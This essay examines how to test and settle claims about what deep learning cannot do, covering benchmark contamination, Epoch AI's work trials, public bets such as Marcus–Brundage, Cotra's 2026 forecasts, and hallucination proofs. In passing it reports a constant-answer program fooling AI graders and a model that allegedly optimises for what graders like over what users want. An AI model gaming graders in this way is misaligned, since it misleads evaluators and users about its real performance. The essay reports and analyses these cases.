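In the example of a test with poor elicitation, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model with the ability passes 30% of the time and a model without it passes 2% of the time, so a pass is 15 times as likely if the model has the ability. A pass would lower the probability of a real limit from 50% to about 6%.

This depends on the assumption that a model without the ability passes only 2% of the time. Suppose it instead passes 20% of the time, because it has trained on the questions or found a shortcut, while a capable model still passes 30% of the time. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model has the ability, and a failure is only about 1.1 times as likely (0.8/0.7) if it doesn't, so neither result should change anyone's mind much.

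Developers commonly train models on test questions, often by accident, because the text they collect from the web includes published questions. Fodor cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions, but only 26% of new questions generated by a program. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in an American mathematics competition. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier. But models scored lower on the 2025 questions, which had been online for less time.

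More recent models show similar gaps. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, wrote new tasks to extend GDPval, a public benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original and 62.9% on the extension, and Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Of the five models listed, Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on the original, at 78.6%, and highest on the extension, at 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone would not usually move a model from last to first, so some of the original scores probably reflect preparation for the public benchmark. Mercor has a commercial interest in new tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

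A new version of a test can also show that a pass was mostly genuine. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it, so Epoch AI tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the new game better, but memory of old strategy guides can't be the main reason for its success.

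Models can also use shortcuts that the testers didn't foresee. In a study that Fodor describes, language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than human experts did. In a follow-up, models trained on neuroscience articles with all the letters in reverse order did slightly better still. The models were probably not using what a scientist gets from reading an abstract. In another study, a program that gave the same answer to every question fooled automated graders about 80% of the time by manipulating the format. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

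Barman and colleagues make a more general point, using a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers can rule out every alternative of this kind. This is a reason to test well outside the range of the earlier examples, and to give less weight to additional correct answers of a familiar kind. It isn't a special reason to distrust machines, since the same problem applies to people.

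Passing a test should count most against a claim that deep learning cannot do something when the questions are new and private, and when people checked the work as well as the final answer. A pass also counts for more if both sides agreed on the test in advance.

### A failure measured with care

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work. It gave them 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

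The graders used the standards they apply to employees. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and Hong and colleagues stress that a task with that score still counts as failed, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. For example, when asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information in it, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

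In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

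This study avoids most of the usual causes of a misleading failure. The models were current, they had tools and background information, and people do these tasks routinely, so the tasks are possible. If a model could replace an Epoch employee, it would very probably have met the standard on at least one task. If we put its chance of failing them all at 5%, the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favor of the claim that no current model can do this work unaided.

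The claim has to stay that narrow because all the tasks come from one organisation with demanding standards, and a model that could revise its work after comments might do much better. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the set after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts most of the time. If researchers remove each task that models master, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however many jobs they have learned to do.

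The study is much weaker evidence for a claim with a deadline, since today's models would probably have failed even if next year's will succeed. If their chance of failing was 90% in that case, the ratio is only 1.1 for the claim that no model will meet the standard on most of these tasks by the end of 2027. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, which is evidence against that claim if the rounds' tasks and grading were comparable. The study provides almost no evidence that deep learning will never do such work. Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who first tried to automate his own job, saw AI fail every task and still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

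In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report another failure on a careful test. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The agents had ample resources and couldn't have remembered the answer, so this is good evidence about current models. However, the test used only one human technique, which may have been unusually hard to match.

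### Checks on a reported failure

1. Find out which model failed and when, and whether anyone has tried a newer one.
2. Make sure that the question has a solution and that the official answer is right.
3. Look at the failed answers, and count separately those that were blank, cut off or in the wrong format.
4. Compare the aids that the test allowed with those that the claim allows, including tools and memory.
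5. See whether the testers tried several setups, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.
6. Check how people do under the same constraints.
7. Estimate how often a model with the ability would have failed this test, and use that figure to calculate the likelihood ratio.

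## What result would refute the claim, and who decides?

A failed test is easier to interpret if the person making a limit claim has said beforehand what would count as success. A refuting result is an observation, named in advance, that would show a limit claim to be false. To name one, the claimant has to specify the system, task, threshold, permitted aids and date, which every usable limit claim needs, and also who will judge the result. People often forget to choose a judge until they disagree about a result.

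### Why a claim should rule something out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic reason for asking what result would refute a claim. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something observable. "Deep learning can't produce real understanding" rules out nothing until someone says what real understanding would enable a system to do. Until then, its supporters can count every failure as evidence for the claim and say that any success is only imitation.

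Popper also recognised that observations don't settle disputes by themselves, because scientists have to decide which reports to accept. He compared them to a jury deciding what happened in a case. For the same reason, a claim that deep learning cannot do something needs someone to judge whether a reported result refutes it.

However, researchers seldom give up a theory after one bad result, and they are often right not to. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, held that they may protect a central idea by revising the assumptions around it. He called a revision progressive if it makes new predictions and some come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the bad result. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look and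 found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody ever found it.

Critics can narrow a claim about what deep learning cannot do after a model succeeds. For example, after o1-preview solved nearly all the small Blocksworld problems, a critic could say that the claim had only ever been about models that answer without reasoning first. This revision is fair if it comes with a new prediction, such as that even much larger models will fail when they have to answer immediately, but not if the critic simply excludes each new model that succeeds.

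### Rewriting a slogan

Take the slogan "Language models don't understand the stories they read." Here is one way to make it testable:

| Field | What the slogan leaves open | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Today's models or all future ones? | Any single system that consists mainly of a neural network trained by gradient descent |
| Task | What counts as understanding? | Answer 25 questions about plot and motives on each of 20 novels that came out after the system's training ended |
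| Threshold | Perfection, or human level? | At least as many correct answers as the median adult who has just read the same books |
| Aids | Notes, searches, human help? | The text and the system's own notes, with no reviews, no human help and at most $1,000 of computing per novel |
| Date | Now, soon or ever? | By 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | The critic or the developer? | Three literature teachers, acceptable to both sides, who mark the answers without knowing who wrote them |

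The claim is now that no such system will reach the threshold by the end of 2028. A score of 90% on the 500 questions has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the two sides also need a rule for close results. They might agree to repeat the test on new novels if the human and machine scores are within three points of each other.

A critic may object that there is more to understanding than answering questions, and a developer may object that $1,000 is too little. It is much better to have these arguments before anyone knows the result. The critic should also say how far a pass would lower their confidence in the original slogan. If their confidence would fall only from 90% to 88%, the test doesn't measure what they care about, and they should propose a different one.

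### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known attempt to do this for AI in general is a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
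3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or a conversation with a non-expert.
7. Write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, both fiction and non-fiction.
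8. Write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a program can check.

Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of the tasks on a list by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

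In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet on an early version of the list, and he didn't respond. Marcus's later version with Brundage leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they depend on advances in hardware.

The terms cover most of the six fields. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task, with a suggested limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The two sides will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide.

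The judges also have to decide whether a task is technically feasible, even if nobody has built a system for it. This protects Brundage from losing just because a task has no commercial value, but it means the judges may have to rule on something nobody has observed.

Marcus and Brundage later amended the terms. The biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, settled on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The system must convert all 20. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left that number to be announced.

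They call this change a softening, but the task is still hard. A system that converts 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and one that converts 99% would do so 82% of the time. Still, they made the change openly and long before the deadline, when neither could know whom it would help.

### What the odds reveal

Let p be the probability that AI will manage at least eight tasks. Brundage's expected gain in dollars is

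2,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

His expected gain is zero when p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. On the money alone, he should take the bet only if he is more confident than that.

Marcus's side of the bet makes money on average if the chance that AI falls short is more than 9%, so even someone who thought AI had an 85% chance of success would gladly take it. Accepting the bet therefore shows only that Marcus puts the chance of failure above 9%, as almost everyone with doubts would. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

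Even the 91% is only a rough guide to what Brundage believed. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also say they made the bet to contribute to public discussion, and someone with that aim may accept slightly unfavourable odds.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). If that was right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. Forecasters on the site also gave AI a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs by then. So forecasters could expect AI to do several of the tasks within five years and still expect Marcus to win. These forecasts are almost two years old and predate AI's recent successes in mathematics,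 so they are weak evidence of Brundage's chances now.

### Tasks for a program and tasks for a jury

Converting proofs is the easiest of the ten tasks to judge, because a program accepts or rejects every step. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician's account of events in May 2026, describes a paper presenting ChatGPT's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Within a week, a system built by the company Logical Intelligence converted the whole paper into the proof-checking language Lean. The mathematician and a colleague then read the result and confirmed that it stated the right theorem. Even this task needs some human judgement, because a proof checker can't determine whether a formal theorem has the meaning the paper's author intended.

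In August, OpenAI published solutions, along with Lean versions, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It reported spending less than $2,000 on each. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. That number matters for a test that requires 20 successes out of 20, because ten published successes are compatible with a high failure rate.

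Other tasks are partly checkable. Anyone can look up whether the cases in a legal brief exist, but a lawyer has to decide whether the argument is cogent. Testers can find bugs in a program of 10,000 lines but can't show that none are left, so the judges will have to decide how long to keep looking.

The tasks that mention prizes depend largely on taste, and experts disagree about taste. In 1974 the Pulitzer jury for fiction unanimously recommended Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow*, but the board gave no prize. Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks, and three of them refer to prizes. Even if AI does the other seven perfectly, he has to persuade the judges that it has produced at least one work of prize-winning quality. A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, since these three tasks seemed closer to superhuman ability than to general intelligence.

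In the discovery task, the judges would have to decide whether an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem counts as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Such a solution is certainly comparable in difficulty to work that wins Nobel Prizes, but a strict judge could reply that answering an old question, however hard, doesn't shift a paradigm.

Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". But *2025 in AI predictions* had already suggested that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Some of the best evidence against Marcus's count came later, including OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution and GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games are much simpler than most commercial ones, so success on them doesn't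 settle the video game task. A generous judge might accept reading, games, proofs and a discovery, which would leave Brundage four tasks short with about a year to go.

Much of the disagreement is about reliability. Marcus's first example of what machines still can't do is avoid making things up. The reading task requires "reliable" answers but doesn't say how many errors are allowed, so one person could pass a system that makes something up in one answer out of 200, and another could fail it.

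A task that depends on taste can still work as a test if both sides trust the judge. In March 2025, Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best of 2025. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) specifies that the papers must be in number theory and meet the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, and that the AI gets no detailed guidance and up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides who wins, although he has money on one side.

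He needed to be at least 75% confident for those odds to make sense. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him saying less than a year later that he now expected to lose. In April 2026, traders in an online prediction market on the question gave AI a 63% chance. Litt said publicly that he was probably wrong, which is good evidence that he will judge fairly. Two other people have bet $1,000 on whether he will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research.

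### A bet that both sceptics conceded early

Besiroglu had been on the sceptical side of an earlier bet. In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this greatly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven results would occur. They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026. For a deadline at the start of 2030, the other side had to stake $3 to win $1. Matthew Barnett later reviewed each of the results:

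| Result | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam questions | Guessing already gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would reach this comfortably in time |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on competition-level programming problems, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
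| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | People may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still a good prediction |
| Tesla cars making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in their lives |

The rules for judging these results were unusually careful. For example, the robot had to start from natural arrangements of dishes, use no pre-programmed movements, and have an error rate below 1%. If the two sides disagreed about a robot, they would email the work's lead author to ask whether it met the conditions.

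Two people took the bet. By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. When Barnett conceded, it was not clear that any two of the results had occurred. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects. Barnett said that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality.

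He had defined the thresholds precisely without finding out how hard they would be to reach. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult competition problems, and only after a new model did surprisingly well on them did he read the problems himself and find that software could already solve some of them. The earlier record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do.

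The number of results needed also matters. Suppose each of the seven had only a 30% chance of occurring in time. If they were independent, the chance of no more than one would be 0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or 33%, so Barnett and Besiroglu would probably have lost even though each result was unlikely. If either all seven occurred or none did, they would have had a 70% chance of winning. Their actual chance would be somewhere in between, because the same progress in AI contributes to several of the results. Brundage, by contrast, could lose even if each of his ten tasks is likely. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, he would have only a 68% chance of getting at least eight.

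Readers also objected that the bet didn't test the claims in the post it answered. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance needn't give two benchmark results a 75% chance, the break-even point for the 2030 version. Losing the bet didn't refute Barnett's wider view either. He moved his median date for AI that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047, but he still expected a large gap between high test scores and a transformed economy. About three years after the offer, a reader observed that the benchmark and mathematics results had all occurred but the dishwashing robot and the Tesla result had not, so a claim about robots and cars alone would have done much better.

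Bets about catastrophe are also hard to arrange because people who expect one have little use for money that arrives afterwards. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky has to repay him with a profit if the world still exists in 2030.

### Ten predictions for 2026

A forecaster who publishes probabilities needs no opponent. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports how they stood on 13 August:

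| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes fit for a festival | Not done |
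| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

The Olympiad prediction was the easiest to score, because several AI systems got full marks. The journal paper was much harder, because "write" was ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. When she made the prediction, she was mainly thinking of the mathematics. If four of the easier tasks and none of the other harder ones succeed by the end of the year, her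 Brier score will be 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16, or 60% worse, if it does.

The judges also changed. In January, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understood AI well, but in August she delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that AI had probably already organised a child's party without anyone reporting it, Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Asking for a specific example was clearly a better check than asking for an opinion. Fable first scored the four-minute film as achieved, but the best examples it found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

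A claim that AI will stay below a certain level is also hard to refute if the available test stops at about that level. Cotra's median forecast was that by December, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people 24 hours, as measured by METR. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure this accurately. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March, explains why she already thought her forecast was too low. METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

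Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, but she points out that such tasks are also easier for AI. Developers can train a model on anything they can score automatically. Claims that a clear result could refute may therefore fail sooner than equally important claims about judgement or taste, and a record of only the first kind will make claims about deep learning's limits look weaker in general than they are.

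### Is a test the right way to judge a scientific idea?

The psychologist Steven Pinker sees Marcus and Davis's questions as ways to probe the scientific hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. He objects to treating them as bets on which Marcus and Davis's case depends. Wrong answers are one kind of evidence against the hypothesis. Another is that GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, which Pinker equates to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak well after about three years. He thinks it makes no sense to fix one test of such a hypothesis for all time, because scientists need more sensitive tests as they learn more.

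This is a good defence of a claim about the human mind. But a limit claim is about what a system can achieve, which Pinker himself treats as a separate, engineering question. A critic who says that a model will never write a sound legal brief because it doesn't think as people do has made a prediction about legal briefs. We can't tell from one good brief how the model produced it, but enough good briefs would refute the prediction.

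Pinker is right that tests should improve. Researchers can replace an old test with a better one as long as they describe the new test before they see its results and keep the old results on record.

### Moving the goalposts

Optimists often describe the cycle that Alexander noticed, in which critics move on to harder tasks, as moving the goalposts. Defenders of the critics reply that nobody has an exact definition of general intelligence. Someone who says that a new model has it is claiming that the model is as flexible as a person, so a critic can reasonably answer by naming an important human ability that the model lacks. The critic doesn't need to have listed all such abilities in advance. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine, also lets the judge ask anything.

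This is a fair answer to someone who announces that general intelligence has arrived, but a much weaker defence of a critic who predicted that deep learning would never acquire a particular ability. If models persistently lack some kind of ability, as Marcus argues, someone should be able to build a test of it that successive models keep failing, even when the individual questions change.

Lakatos's distinction applies when a critic revises a claim. Suppose a critic says that models can't reason about physical objects, and a new model answers all the published questions. The critic may reply that the model has only learned common situations and will fail when the objects are unfamiliar. If the model then fails on new questions about unfamiliar objects but does well on familiar ones, we have learned something from the revision. If it does equally well on both and the critic moves on to social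 reasoning, the claim about physical objects has failed. The critic may make the new claim, but anyone counting past claims should record the first as refuted and date the second from the revision.

### A testable claim can still be a bad bet

Filling in all six fields makes a claim easier to check, but not more likely to be true. Barnett and Besiroglu had excellent criteria but still conceded within two years.

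A critic can also make a claim safer by setting a high threshold. "No AI will do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027" is at least as probable as "No AI will do four of them", because any system that does eight has also done four. But the safer claim rules out less of what AI might do. Popper valued bold theories because they rule out more and so are easier to refute.

Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten tasks in their bet would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much weaker evidence of its absence. Suppose AI manages the first six tasks and the proofs but writes no great books or screenplays and makes no great discoveries. Marcus will win because AI completed only seven tasks, although most people can't do the other three either.

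### Asking the same of optimists

The claim that deep learning will eventually succeed at a task is even harder to refute than the claim that it never will. No number of failures can refute the first claim, because success might still come later, so optimists need to give a date.

People who make predictions also need to accept the result when the date arrives. Musk forecast that AI would outsmart any single person in 2025. After that forecast failed, he wrote on 31 August 2026 that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level". Marcus complains that Musk has just moved the date back by two years. The new prediction is slightly narrower, since it excludes physical work, but Musk didn't present it as a correction of the old one. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

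Other optimists have done better by making forecasts that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, checked its own forecasts for the first year. Its forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025 proved too high. Epoch AI found that the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many. Whether the forecast was nearly right therefore depends on whether "AI" means one model or all of them together, so an optimist has to specify the system too.

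The most carefully drafted recent example is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US economic output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. At those odds, his side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning.

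The bet's terms specify the official data series and settle several possible disputes in advance. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession won't count. If official statistics include AI systems in the population, the bet will still count only humans. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet.

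Despite the title, the terms don't require AI to have caused the growth, although it is hard to think of another likely cause of growth that fast. If the government stops publishing the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the two sides have not yet chosen one.

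## What do these steps give on a claim that is open now?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations, and many critics think that nobody can stop systems built on language models from producing them.

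Taylor Voss, a reporter describing other people's research, put the claim strongly in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (2026), calling hallucinations "an inherent characteristic of current LLM architectures, not a fixable bug". The computer scientist Erik J. Larson, a long-standing critic of AI, makes a weaker claim. According to Mind Matters News's summary, he thinks the problem is inherent in how the models work, and developers could reduce it only by adopting new methods. Voss refers only to "current" architectures and Larson allows that new methods could help, so neither is quite making a claim about all future systems.

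### Three strengths and a threshold

Taken literally, "cannot be stopped from inventing facts" is too easy to refute. A system that answers every question with "I don't know" never invents anything. If the system may not say "I don't know", the claim is true but uninteresting, because no person could avoid inventing facts either. A useful threshold therefore has to limit wrong answers and require a good number of right ones.

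Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a suitable test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. Suppose the standard is to get at least 70% of new questions of this kind right and at most 1% wrong, without searching the web, and to decline the rest. The claim then has three strengths:

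- The present claim: no system built on a language model meets the standard in December 2026.
- The dated claim: none will meet it by 31 December 2028.
- The never claim: none ever will, as long as its main part is a language model trained by gradient descent.

### What the proofs leave open

The most general proof covers every computer program. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues adapted the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor had used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short version:

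1. List every possible language model as number 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every possible question in the same way.
2. Note what model 0 answers to question 0, what model 1 answers to question 1, and so on down the list.
3. Define the true answer to each question as something other than the answer just noted.
4. Every model is now wrong about at least one question.

This proof is valid, but step 3 invents a truth to defeat the models. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs a truth defined from outside the set of models, and nobody has shown that the facts of chemistry or case law fit that definition. The proof also counts "I don't know" as an answer that can be wrong, a premise that no longer holds if the developer lets the model decline to answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) repeats the construction for models that spread probability over several answers.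 Its title mentions an "oracle escape"; an oracle is a source of answers outside the model.

Mohsin and colleagues add that every model errs on infinitely many questions. Their proof mistakenly assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model still gets only one bad question. The theorem still holds, because assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on gives each model infinitely many bad ones. But infinitely many errors can be a tiny share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but hardly any whole numbers are powers of ten. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a 2025 reply to the inevitability proofs, makes this point in its title.

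Two more results in the survey have premises that are just as easy to spot. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. It needn't be if it can decline. The other result is that a model of finite size can't store unlimited facts, which matters less if the system can look things up. (Looking things up has helped only partly so far. Voss reports that legal AI tools still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.)

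The most informative argument concerns rare facts. In 2024 Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, must invent some facts if it is calibrated. Calibrated here means roughly that the probability the model gives to statements matches how common they are in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. A calibrated base model names a date about as often as its training text does, even for people it has never read about, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

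Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that can say "I don't know". In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, this is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. A model that is miscalibrated by 18 percentage points therefore escapes the bound altogether.

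Developers can change this premise, and usually do, by training base models further before release. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

They attribute the remaining errors to the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When a model is 30% confident in an answer, guessing on one of those nine earns an expected 0.3 points, and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. They propose stating such penalties in the question to make clear how confident a model must be before answering.

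Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being fixable, but anyone can check the counterexample. Its weakness is that the program knows very little and would get far fewer than 70% of answers right. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce all the valid ones. So a model may have to give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. None of these proofs shows that a model can't get 70% right and 1% wrong.

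### What the newest models do

Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. It also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. From these we can work out how often a model is wrong overall:

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
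|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 45–66% | 1.4–2.3% | 33–53% | 4.2% |

The figures for Gemini are ranges because they come from indirect evidence. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the rate and lists the model among those that got at least 45% right. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini's net score can't be above 64. That means it got at most about 66% right.

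Neither model meets the standard. Fable 5.2 answers enough questions correctly, but it guesses wrong on more than half of the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses very little but answers fewer questions correctly. Fable's wrong answers fell only because it got more questions right, since the share it declined or got partly right stayed at 9%.

Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best score was 44 when GPT-6 Astra led the table and is now 67, even though the new version left out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the published and private questions are almost the same, so models don't seem to have memorised the answers. The lowest hallucination rate was 17% when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model and is now 4%. But a model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer,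 which is why the standard also requires right answers. In the snapshot led by GPT-6 Astra, a model with about a billion parameters had a rate of only 1%.

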